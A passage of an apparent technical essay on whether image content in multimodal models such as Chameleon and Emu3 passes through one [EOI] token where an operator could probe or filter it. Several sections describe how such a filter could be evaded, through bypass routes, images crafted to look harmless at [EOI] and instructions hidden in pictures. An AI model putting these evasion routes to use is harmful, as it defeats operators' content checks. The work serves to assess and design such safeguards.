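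Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, found similar timing in Chameleon by other methods. They averaged the vectors at all the image positions and trained linear probes to tell 31 concepts apart. Accuracy was low at the input, peaked at layer 8 and then declined. They also added heavy noise to the image positions, one layer at a time, and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. Noise stopped affecting Chameleon's answers at around layers 8 to 11, so the information needed to answer had left the image positions by then. This fits a transfer to [EOI], whose overlap jumps at the same depth, though neither test shows where the content went.

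### Swapping one animal for another

Overlap shows that [EOI] contains the class but not that the model uses it, since Janus's [EOI] also contains the class and Janus doesn't use it. Serra and colleagues therefore used activation patching. They chose 20 kinds of animal, with 100 images of each, and arranged them in ten pairs, such as bee-eater and cheetah. Within each pair, they replaced the [EOI] vectors from an image of one animal with those from an image of the other.

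They changed only the vectors at [EOI], so the text positions could still attend directly to every token of the original picture. Even so, in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, the predicted class switched from the animal in the picture to the animal whose vectors they had patched in.

A switch in the top answer is a coarse measure, so they also compared the full set of next-word probabilities after the swap, $q$, with the probabilities the model gives for the other animal's image, $p$:

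$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

Suppose the model gives "bee-eater" a probability of 0.9 on a bee-eater photograph and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other words. After patching, it gives "bee-eater" 0.7, "cheetah" 0.2 and those other words the same 0.1. The similarity is 0.7 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.8.

In an earlier version of the paper, Serra and colleagues measured this similarity layer by layer. Substituting the vector at a single early layer of Chameleon-7B had almost no effect, because the image content hadn't reached [EOI]. At layer 15 the similarity peaked at 0.86, and the prediction switched 75% of the time. By the last layer the effect had nearly vanished, because the image content had already passed to the text positions. When they instead substituted the attention modules' input at [EOI] in every layer, similarity reached about 0.95 in Chameleon-7B and 0.87 in Chameleon-34B.

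A filter could apparently inspect [EOI] at around layer 12 and overwrite it in time to change the answer, at least when the question is which animal the picture shows. Class information builds up at [EOI] between layers 5 and 10, and text positions keep reading it from there until about layer 26 of 32. A substitution that began as late as 60% of the way through the network, around layer 19, still gave a similarity above 0.75.

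The patching experiment swapped whole categories and scored a single word. Serra and colleagues chose the 20 animals by hand to be varied, and a model doesn't need much visual detail to tell a bee-eater from a cheetah. Nobody has shown by patching that details such as a licence plate, the number of people in a room or the text on a sign pass through the same token, so an operator who wants to block them can't assume that they do.

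The route may also depend on what the user asks. Qwen3-VL-4B names objects through the direct pathway, but it switched to the text-mediated one when Salazar and colleagues asked it where one object was relative to another. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the text-mediated pathway. The researchers didn't test Chameleon or Emu3. The patching experiment on those models used essentially one prompt, with an added instruction to answer briefly for Chameleon-34B, which had refused the original wording. It therefore doesn't show whether their route changes with the question.

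### Blocking the token

Patching shows that the model uses [EOI]. To test whether [EOI] is necessary, Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to that token alone. Chameleon-7B's captioning score on MS-COCO fell from 0.48 to 0.04. When they blocked the 32nd image token instead, the score was 0.49. The attention a token draws therefore doesn't determine whether it is necessary.

Emu3 kept about half of its captioning score (0.32, down from 0.63). This, along with its lower overlap and smaller share of switched predictions, makes Emu3's gate look considerably leakier than Chameleon's.

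Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and understanding images. To get a single model that could do both, as Chameleon can, Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating version on 37,500 examples from the training sets of VQAv2 and MS-COCO and 150,000 from a set of visual instructions. Their Emu3 results come from this fine-tuned model. An operator would be more likely to use the released version for understanding images, Emu3-Chat, to answer questions about pictures, but the study doesn't establish whether that version has a gate. Fine-tuning can change whether a model has one, since Serra and colleagues also used it to remove the gate from both Chameleon-7B and Emu3.

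All of these experiments follow content from an image to the text after it. Chameleon and Emu3 also generate images from the user's text, and the [EOI] marker comes only after the new image tokens. A check at [EOI] could therefore prevent the model from describing a forbidden picture but not from generating one, though an operator could still withhold the finished picture.

### How much one vector can hold

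In Emu3, a single vector has just enough room in principle for the complete image code, so its gate need not be a capacity bottleneck. Chameleon-7B has more room to spare. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, gives the size of Chameleon's image code as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token then carries at most $\log_2 8{,}192 = 13$ bits, so

$$\text{image code: } 1{,}024 \times 13 = 13{,}312 \text{ bits}$$

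An [EOI] vector in Chameleon-7B is 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, the same size as one in Emu3, so in theory it could hold Chameleon's whole image code almost five times over. The experiments require far less capacity, since picking one of 100 equally common animals takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

A model may not be able to use all 65,536 bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) froze a language model and optimised a single input vector for each passage until the model could reproduce the passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors also have 4,096 numbers, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The information the vector supplied, measured as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text, was about 4,900 bits. It was about 4,500 bits for random sequences of words, so the limit depended little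 on how predictable the text was.

That is roughly 7% of the theoretical capacity and less than the 13,312 bits of the image code. If a similar limit applies to [EOI], the token may be a capacity bottleneck in practice. The comparison is loose, though. Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector for each text, while Chameleon has to compute its [EOI] vector in one pass. On the other hand, text positions read [EOI] at many layers, and its vector changes from one layer to the next, so they could collect more than a single vector holds. The image code also contains less than 13,312 bits of information, because neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other.

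A real limit on the capacity of [EOI] could give an operator some protection, because content beyond the limit could not get through whatever the attacker did. Neither estimate of that capacity is low enough to help much. Chameleon's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so tokens carry at most 16 bits each and a written instruction of 100 tokens takes at most 1,600 bits. If someone puts such an instruction in a picture, [EOI] has room for both the instruction and an ordinary description of the scene.

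## Models in which no such token forms, and possible reasons

Most developers of multimodal models start from a finished language model instead of training on images and text from scratch. Serra and colleagues tested four models built this way and found no gate in any of them. In one run they blocked the text positions from attending to [EOI], and in another from attending to the image tokens:

| Model | VQAv2, no block | [EOI] blocked | Image tokens blocked | MS-COCO captions, no block | [EOI] blocked | Image tokens blocked |
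|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Blocking [EOI] never lowered scores on these two tests by more than 0.02. Its largest effect on any test was in LLaVA, where the neighbourhood overlap for animal classes at the output fell from 0.50 to 0.45. Blocking the image tokens ruined the captions in all four models.

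The two scores of 0.00 are suspiciously low. VQAv2 has many yes-or-no questions, so a model that had only lost the image should still get some of them right, as Pixtral and VILA-U did. LLaVA and Janus probably stopped giving usable answers, which would mean the knockout did more than remove information. That doesn't affect the results for [EOI], where the scores hardly moved.

Knockouts can miss a route that the model uses but doesn't need. Serra and colleagues ruled this out for LLaVA by patching. The model kept naming the animal in the original picture no matter which layer's [EOI] vector they replaced. They report no such test for Pixtral, Janus or VILA-U, so the evidence for those three comes from knockouts alone.

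### Image information that the model doesn't use

In LLaVA and VILA-U, a probe at [EOI] would detect little class information. LLaVA's overlap at [EOI] starts at about 0.2 and falls below 0.1, while the overlap for its ordinary image tokens stays above 0.4 on average. Pixtral's [EOI] holds more class information than LLaVA's, and Janus's holds more still.

When Serra and colleagues knocked out the image tokens but let the text positions read [EOI], class overlap at the output fell from 0.65 to 0.06 in Janus and from 0.63 to 0.06 in Pixtral. This suggests that neither model can use the information in [EOI].

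The class information probably reaches Janus's [EOI] as a by-product of the encoder. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that image vectors from a pretrained encoder are already organised by meaning when they enter the language model, whereas text tokens acquire their meaning over several layers. If every image vector already contains information about the animal, [EOI] can pick up the class by averaging them in one layer of attention. This can happen without later tokens learning to read the class from [EOI].

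A probe is also easier to evade, even if it is accurate, when it reads a token that has no effect on the model's output. In Chameleon, someone who alters a picture until its [EOI] vector looks harmless also changes most of the information that the text positions receive from the image. In Janus, the [EOI] vector could look harmless while the image tokens still pass the forbidden content to the text positions. The probe's accuracy on ordinary images depends on the [EOI] vector matching the content of the image tokens, but Janus can function without that match.

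### Three proposed causes

Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons why Chameleon and Emu3 have a gate, all of which involve the separation between image and text vectors.

- **Generating images.** A model that has to produce images as well as text may keep separate representations for each.
- **Training from scratch.** A model that learns from both kinds of data from the start may develop a separate region of its vector space for each. A model that starts from a language model inherits a space arranged around text.
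- **Low-level image codes.** Codes for local appearance are further from words than the output of a text-aligned encoder is, so the model needs somewhere to turn one into the other.

Here is how the six model families compare:

| Model family | Generates images | Trained from scratch on both | Low-level image codes | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but leakier |
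| LLaVA-OneVision | No | No | No | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | No | No |
| Janus | Yes | No | No | No |
| VILA-U | Yes | No | No | No |

Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no gate, so training a model to generate images isn't enough to produce one. VILA-U is the better evidence because it uses the same discrete tokens to read and generate images. Janus uses a different form for each, so it never has to predict the kind of image token that it reads. VILA-U also shows that discrete codes alone don't produce a gate, at least when the codes come from text-aligned features. Generating images may still be necessary, since every model with a gate does it.

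Janus's entry in the low-level codes column is worth checking, because a model with such codes, a pretrained language model and no gate would show that the codes aren't sufficient to produce one either. An appendix to Serra and colleagues' paper lists Janus's visual encoder as "VQ", but the main text lists it as SigLIP. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) describes a later version, Janus-Pro-1B, as using SigLIP to understand images and VQ codes to generate them. The appendix entry most likely refers to image generation.

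Training from scratch and low-level codes always occur together in this sample, so either could cause the gate to form, or both might be needed. Serra and colleagues call the gate "a structural consequence of jointly training a multimodal generator" with low-level tokenization, but evidence from six model families can't establish that.

Their own fine-tuning result also counts against a strong reading of that claim. After a short fine-tuning run with [EOI] hidden from the text, Chameleon-7B and Emu3 could answer questions and write captions almost as well without the token. Their training history and image codes were still the same, so these conditions may make a gate likely, but a model can meet them without keeping one.

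Another possible explanation is the attention mask, though nobody seems to have tested it. In Chameleon, the mask keeps a token for a patch near the top of the picture from receiving information from the patches below. [EOI] can attend to all the patches, so it is a natural place to combine their information. In a model with a pretrained encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch before the language model starts. Each image token can then carry some information about the whole scene, and the text positions can attend to any of them.

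Some evidence suggests that a decoder without an encoder has to do more of this work itself. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) found that image vectors move away from their starting values in much earlier layers when a model has no encoder, while text vectors change at about the same rate either way. This is consistent with early layers doing the encoder's work, but it doesn't show that the result ends up in one token.

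### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate training history from image codes, a team would have to train four versions of one model. Two would start from scratch and two from a pretrained language model, and in each pair one would receive low-level codes and the other text-aligned features. All four would generate images. Then the team would block and patch [EOI] in each. The possible explanations predict different results:

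| Explanation | Scratch, low-level | Scratch, text-aligned | Pretrained, low-level | Pretrained, text-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch is enough | Gate | Gate | None | None |
| Low-level codes are enough | Gate | None | Gate | None |
| Either is enough | Gate | Gate | Gate | None |
| Both are necessary | Gate | None | None | None |

Chameleon and Emu3 belong in the first of these four columns, and Janus and VILA-U in the last. All the explanations make the same predictions for those two columns, so the existing results can't distinguish between the explanations.

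The versions would need the same data, size, attention mask and markers. Each would also need several training runs, because a gate might form in some runs and not in others. A fifth version, trained from scratch on low-level codes but only to produce text, would show whether generating images is necessary for a gate to form.

Researchers have already trained models that belong in the two middle columns, though for other purposes. To compare image tokenizers, Li and colleagues taught pretrained Qwen3 language models to read and generate discrete image codes. One of their comparisons is close to ideal for this question, because they trained the same tokenizer, UniTok, with and without a loss that pulls image codes towards captions. The version with the loss produced codes more closely associated with object names but reconstructed pictures less accurately. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter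 model with Chameleon's own tokenizer. Finding a gate in that model would show that training from scratch is unnecessary, while finding none would show that low-level codes are not sufficient.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image-generating models from scratch because they thought knowledge inherited from a language model "confounds any conclusions" about multimodal training. They compared several image inputs within one design, including SigLIP 2 features, the compressed output of autoencoders, and raw pixels. Testing these models for a gate would show how the image input affects whether one forms when training history is the same.

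Tong and colleagues let all the tokens of an image attend to each other in both directions. If [EOI] is useful because of the order of attention, all their models may lack a gate, whatever their image input. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* describes some encoder-free models trained with attention in both directions and others trained with attention only to earlier tokens. Comparing the routes image information takes in these two sets of models would test this explanation directly.

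Researchers could also test the contribution of image generation on existing models. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, started from one pretrained language model, fed it raw pixels, and trained one version to understand images, another to generate them and a third to do both. When all tokens shared the same parameters, learning both tasks lowered one measure of generated image quality from 7.05 to 5.92. Giving the generated image tokens their own parameters avoided this loss. The result supports Serra and colleagues' premise that generating images can favour separate processing, but it doesn't show whether the separation produces a gate.

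Small training runs could give the wrong answer about whether a gate forms. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) divides what a model learns from an image into global information, which survives when the image is shuffled, and layout information, which doesn't and which includes anything the model has to read. Models without an encoder had global information after a billion training tokens, but layout information came much later. Early in training, a model might pass the little global information it has through one token, then develop other routes as it learns to use layout. The team would therefore have to train the models long enough to read text in images, and test for a gate at several points during training.

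### Newer models and the word "native"

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the [EOI] test on a native model newer than Emu3, so it is unclear whether the gate is common among such models or specific to two designs from 2024.

Searching for candidates is harder because "native" has several meanings. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, use it for a model trained from scratch to understand text and images. Wu, Diao and colleagues mean that images enter and leave the model as pixels, and explicitly not that the model was trained from scratch. *PACE* (2026) applies the word to models without a separate vision encoder. It describes its own model as trained from scratch, although that model was built on the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B. An operator therefore can't infer from the label "native" that a model has a gate.

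*PACE* contains an indirect hint about routes in encoder-free models. Serra and colleagues pointed out that if [EOI] summarises the image, the model could discard earlier image tokens and save computation. *PACE* discarded image tokens in stages after the first four layers and kept a quarter of them overall. Its model's score on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, fell by 9.7%, while that of Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, fell by 43.7%.

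A gate would explain this tolerance, but so would redundant image tokens. The choice of tokens also mattered a great deal. FastV, an older pruning method, kept the same share of tokens in the same model but cut the model's score on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, by 63.3%, compared with 1.0% for PACE. If the content had already moved to [EOI], it should matter less which image tokens remain. But FastV does all its pruning in one step, perhaps before such a transfer could finish.

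The closest causal study of newer models used prompts without images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, computed a direction $v$ that separates image vectors from text vectors, and then removed that direction from the model's internal states as it worked on written problems:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

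Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $v$. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use separate representations for understanding and for generating images, so the team computed a direction for each. Removing the generation direction hurt performance on spatial problems more than on symbolic ones, by 16.8 percentage points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding representations, but removing directions from those never selectively affected performance on spatial problems. As with Janus's [EOI], a probe's success did not indicate where an intervention would work.

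### Tokens inherited from the vision encoder

A model without a gate at [EOI] might have a chokepoint elsewhere. One candidate is a small group of image tokens with unusually long vectors. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the vision encoder in LLaVA-7B typically produces three to five of these per image. Their vectors have lengths above 100, while those of most other tokens are below 60. In the language model, each one receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token.

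Attention sinks often contain little information, but the inherited sinks contain quite a lot. Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that no information could pass between them, and looked at the words the model associated with each image token. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the inherited sinks were strongly associated with "cat" or "person", and ordinary tokens much less so. Luo and colleagues distinguish inherited sinks from those that arise inside the language model, which have large values in different positions of the vector.

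The team then gave the model only the sink tokens, or only the others, and tested it on 600 questions. With the sinks alone, the model did well on global questions about simple pictures. Removing the sinks improved its answers to local questions about complex pictures. A monitor could use these tokens to detect the main subject of a photograph, but information about a small sign in the background would probably reach the text another way.

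Even for the main subject, the sinks may not be the only route, or the most important one. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced selected image tokens with an average taken over many images. It compared the tokens that cover an object with "register" tokens, which other researchers suspect of storing global information. In all three models tested, naming and locating an object both depended on the tokens that cover it. These tokens are in a different place in every picture, and a large object covers many of them, so an operator has no fixed place among them to put a check.

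### Instruction tokens

Image content may also gather in the user's text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers, along with an instruction about which to follow. They blocked attention between groups of tokens and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

$$I = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tilde P(y) - P(y)\right) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \tilde P)$$

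Here $y$ is the answer the instruction calls for, and $P$ and $\tilde P$ are the probabilities before and after the block. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and the score is negative if the block makes $y$ less likely. For example, if a block lowers the probability of $y$ from 0.9 to 0.5, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the score is −0.37.

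In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the path from the image to the instruction tokens produced large negative scores, while blocking the direct path from the image to the generated words had little effect. In the deeper layers, it was possible to predict from the instruction tokens, with more than 95% accuracy, which source the model would follow. The words that named the source mattered, but nearby words about the answer's format did not, so position alone doesn't explain the result.

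A probe on these tokens could show an operator whether the model is about to rely on the image, which is different from showing what the image contains. The experiment also covers only cases where image and text conflict, and the site changes with other tasks. *From Vision to Language* (2026) examined prompts in which a model must choose between two descriptions of a picture, and found that image information went mainly to the nouns in those descriptions. Because the user writes the prompt, the user decides which words can receive image content. An operator would have to find the right tokens again for each request and couldn't count on any particular word being there.

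### Padding tokens in image editors

In image editors, padding tokens are a more stable candidate. An editor such as FLUX.2 takes a reference picture and a written instruction and produces a new picture. The instruction is usually shorter than the text sequence the model expects, so padding tokens fill the remaining places. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* that these tokens pick up content from the reference picture and pass it to the new one.

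They blocked each route in turn and counted how often a property of the reference disappeared from the result. They also copied text-token vectors from one edit into another and counted how often the property came along. An AI model judged the pictures:

| Experiment | Colour | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when text tokens can't read the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
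| Lost when the new image can't read the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Transferred by copying all text tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Transferred by copying padding tokens only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Transferred by copying instruction words only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The padding tokens are close to a chokepoint for colour and style, although Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably has backup routes. A person's identity goes directly from the reference picture to the new one. Ge and colleagues say that blocking the text route barely changes identity, but this is hard to reconcile with the loss of identity in 45.6% of cases. That loss may be a side effect of disturbing the rest of the edit. The copying experiment is better evidence for their claim, since identity almost never moved with the text tokens.

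An operator could plausibly use the padding tokens to stop an image editor from copying an artist's style. To stop it from putting a real person into a new scene, the operator would have to check the direct route between the two pictures, through the image tokens.

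## Completeness: does all image content pass the chokepoint?

A check on FLUX.2's padding tokens would miss a person's face, because the face reaches the new image by another route. Chameleon and Emu3 pass much image content through [EOI], but their text positions can also attend to the image tokens directly. If this bypass carries anything the operator's policy covers, premise 2 fails.

### Two meanings of complete mediation

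Saltzer and Schroeder used "complete mediation" to mean that a system checks every access. Statisticians and economists call mediation full or complete when a cause affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the mediator. For example, a drug might prevent strokes only by lowering blood pressure.

Neither property implies the other. An operating system can check every access even if the checks are spread across many places, and all image content could pass through [EOI] in a model that has no check there. But an operator who relies on a single check at [EOI] needs both. The check must run on every image, which is ordinary software engineering, and [EOI] must fully mediate the content the policy covers, which depends on the network.

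Causal analysis gives this second condition an exact form. Let $D$ be the image, with $D=0$ for the cheetah and $D=1$ for the bee-eater. Let $M(d)$ be the [EOI] vectors that image $d$ produces in all layers. Then $Y(d,m)$ is the probability of the answer "bee-eater" when the image tokens come from image $d$ and the [EOI] vectors are $m$. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, give these definitions, where $E$ is the average over cases:

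| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$ | Image tokens and [EOI] |
| Natural direct | $E[Y(1,M(d)) - Y(0,M(d))]$ | Image tokens only |
| Natural indirect | $E[Y(d,M(1)) - Y(d,M(0))]$ | [EOI] only |
| Controlled direct | $E[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$ | Image tokens only, with [EOI] held at a chosen $m$ |

The total effect is the indirect effect at $d=0$ plus the direct effect at $d=1$. Suppose the model answers "bee-eater" with probability 0.02 on the cheetah photograph, 0.92 on the bee-eater photograph, and 0.80 on the cheetah photograph when activation patching replaces its [EOI] vectors with the bee-eater's. The total effect is 0.90, of which 0.78 is indirect and 0.12 is direct. The restoration score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 0.87 here.

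Social scientists can rarely set the mediator. If they only observe it, a hidden factor that affects both the mediator and the outcome can create a false direct effect or hide a real one. Researchers who study a network don't have this problem, since they can set [EOI] to any vector and rerun the same image.

In Chameleon-7B, replacing the input to the attention modules at [EOI] in every layer gave next-word probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 to those for the other animal. The probability of any word or set of words can differ by at most one minus the similarity, so the direct effect of the image tokens on the animal's name was at most about 0.05 on average.

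### Why a small average is not enough

Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, distinguish a direct effect that averages zero from one that is zero for every individual. They call the stricter condition the "sharp null of full mediation". For a multimodal model, it has to hold for every prompt $t$ as well:

$$Y(x, m, t) = Y(x', m, t) \quad \text{for all images } x, x', \text{ all [EOI] vectors } m \text{ and all prompts } t$$

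Here $Y$ is the probability of any reply that the policy covers. Suppose the direct effect is zero for 999,000 out of a million images and 0.9 for the remaining 1,000. The average is 0.0009, which a researcher explaining the model's usual behaviour can reasonably ignore. But someone trying to get content past a filter needs only one of those 1,000 images and can reuse it. An average can also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel.

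One of Kwon and Roth's examples shows what a violation looks like. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, researchers told some men how many other men approved of women working outside the home. These men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and their wives later applied for more jobs. To test whether the sign-ups explained the whole effect, Kwon and Roth considered the cases in which the man would not have signed up with or without the information. They estimated that in at least 11% of these cases, the information still led to a job application, so the outcome changed without a change in the mediator, the sign-up. The equivalent for a gate would be two images that produce the same [EOI] vectors but different replies.

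Huber and colleagues note that their test can't detect direct effects that appear only in combinations of cause and mediator that never occur in the data. They consider such effects unlikely in most empirical work, because only a very particular mechanism would produce them. This is less reassuring for a filter, because replacing the [EOI] vectors of a forbidden image with harmless ones creates exactly such a combination, and an attacker can search for images that exploit it.

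The condition is less strict if the operator withholds the whole reply whenever a probe raises an alarm. Content can then bypass [EOI], as long as [EOI] also holds a recognisable copy of it. This may well be the case for ordinary photographs, as it is for animal classes in Janus. But a copy isn't guaranteed if someone has designed the image to avoid leaving one.

### Counting the routes

Take a prompt with 1,024 image tokens, one [EOI] and 20 text tokens, in a network of 32 layers. Count one link for each layer in which a text position can attend to a given earlier position:

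$$\text{text to [EOI]: } 20 \times 1 \times 32 = 640$$

$$\text{text to image tokens: } 20 \times 1{,}024 \times 32 = 655{,}360$$

About 99.9% of these links bypass the gate. Each token of the reply adds 32 links to [EOI] and 32,768 to the image tokens. Content that reaches one text token can then spread to later ones through the 190 links per layer among the 20 text tokens.

The count doesn't show how much information each link carries, and after training most of them may carry almost none. But the architecture leaves the links open, so an operator would have to close them by changing the attention mask, as some designers of built-in bottlenecks do. The links also have plenty of unused capacity. When Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to [EOI] during fine-tuning, 15,000 examples were enough for Chameleon-7B and Emu3 to learn to send most of the needed information through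 the image tokens.

### Rereading the knockout results

Blocking [EOI] shows what a model can do with the bypass alone. Serra and colleagues also made the opposite cut, labeled "text → img". By their definition, this cut stops the text from attending to the positions before [EOI] but not to [EOI] itself, so the text keeps some access to the image despite the label. The remaining score shows what the gate can support alone, and the drop in score measures what the bypass was adding.

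| Model | Cut | VQAv2 | MS-COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | Animal-class overlap at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | [EOI] | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| | Last image token | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | [EOI] | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
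| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

When only the gate is open, Chameleon-7B keeps all its information about the animal's class, but only 78% of its VQAv2 score, 56% of its MS-COCO score and half of its Flickr30k score. A caption needs more than the name of the main object, and much of that additional information seems to depend on the bypass. The patching experiments could not have shown this loss because they scored a single animal name.

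For Emu3 on VQAv2, the route that bypasses [EOI] matters more than [EOI] itself. Blocking the image tokens lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.42, while blocking [EOI] lowers it only to 0.48. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the image tokens does less damage than blocking [EOI] in both models, but for Emu3 this is true only of captions, not of answers to questions. With 2,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.06 is unlikely to be chance.

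A pair of measures from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, helps to compare the two gates. For a chosen set of attention heads, they measured how much of the model's performance those heads could reproduce alone, and how much the model could still do without them. If we apply the same idea to MS-COCO captions, the two gates fall short in opposite ways:

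| Model | Score kept with the gate alone | Score kept without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 56% | 8% |
| Emu3 | 86% | 51% |

A filter that blanked [EOI] would almost stop Chameleon-7B from captioning ordinary photographs, but Emu3 would keep half its score. A probe at [EOI], however, can read most of the information Emu3 needs for a caption and considerably less of what Chameleon-7B needs.

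Chameleon-7B's two losses on MS-COCO, 0.44 and 0.21, add up to more than its whole score of 0.48, so the routes can't be independent. The image tokens support a score of only 0.04 alone but add 0.21 when the gate is open. Assuming the model would score about zero without an image, we can split the 0.48 into 0.44 for the gate and 0.04 for the bypass, or into 0.27 for the gate and 0.21 for the bypass. For this reason, Huber and colleagues' formula evaluates the direct and indirect effects at opposite values of $d$.

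Most of the bypass in Chameleon-7B seems to involve one token. Blocking only the last image token causes 76–82% of the performance drop caused by blocking all the image tokens, depending on the test. These numbers contradict the statement in the study's appendix that no special token except [EOI] plays a significant role. In the larger Chameleon-34B, blocking the last image token never lowers performance by more than 0.02. Serra and colleagues don't report the effect of blocking all the image tokens in that model, so the size of its bypass is unknown.

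An operator could add a second probe at Chameleon-7B's last image token, but the cut may have lowered the scores by disrupting attention rather than by removing content. Patching the token from one picture into another would help distinguish between these two explanations.

### Answers that need no image

Knockout scores on VQAv2 are harder to interpret than caption scores, because a model can answer many of the questions by guessing. Pixtral and VILA-U, which seem not to use [EOI], still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with their image tokens blocked, while their caption scores fell to near zero.

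If $f$ is the score a model would get without an image, $s_0$ its normal score and $s$ its score after a cut, the share of the image's contribution that survives is

$$\frac{s - f}{s_0 - f}$$

Serra and colleagues don't report scores without an image for Chameleon or Emu3, and the result depends heavily on that score, $f$. The 78% above for Chameleon-7B's gate assumes $f$ is zero. The model scored 0.25 with [EOI] blocked. If that block did no other damage, $f$ is at most 0.25 and the gate's share is at least 58%. But if Chameleon-7B guesses as well without an image as Pixtral and VILA-U do, $f$ is about 0.38 and the share is only 15%. The same value of $f$ would give Emu3's gate 21% and its bypass 53%. Running both models on blank images would measure $f$ directly.

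Testa and colleagues ran such a baseline in *From Vision to Language*, where models chose between two descriptions of a video. When the descriptions differed in the cause of an event, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 81% of the time with the video and 62% without it. The video therefore added 19 points. Blocking attention from the user's text to the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, most of that gain. Blocking attention from the response to the video changed accuracy by 0.25 points.

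### Direct and text-mediated pathways

A model with no gate at [EOI] might still have a chokepoint if all the image content passes through the question tokens. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this in four LLaVA models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they blocked attention in nine layers at a time and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image in the earliest layers lowered that probability by about 60% on average. The probability dropped again when they blocked the same attention around layer 10, mostly because the question tokens lost access to the patches that showed the object being asked about. Blocking the final token from attending to the image made little difference.

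Salazar and colleagues showed in July 2026 that such results can be misleading. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object was relative to another, and locating an object in the picture. For each task they drew 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a grid and also used natural photographs, from 146 for naming to 3,407 for location. The model's accuracy was near or below chance when it was given a black image instead, so it needed the picture to do the tasks.

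In their main experiment, they paired two images that had different answers to the same question. For questions about left and right in photographs, the second image was a mirror image of the first. They kept only pairs where the model answered both correctly, then replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer with those computed for the other image. The question tokens and image tokens now held different answers, so the model's reply showed which tokens it was using.

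They also replaced the image with random noise while patching in question-token vectors from a normal run, to see whether the question tokens held enough information by themselves. Finally, they blocked each pathway in all layers. In the table, the first four columns of numbers are percentages and the last two are changes in percentage points:

| Task | Images | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on black image | Answer follows question tokens | Accuracy with noise image and patched question tokens | Direct pathway blocked | Image-to-question links blocked |
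|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Shapes | 100.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming | Photographs | 97.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 81.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation | Shapes | 100.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation | Photographs | 85.1 | 26.4 | 91.4 | 94.9 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
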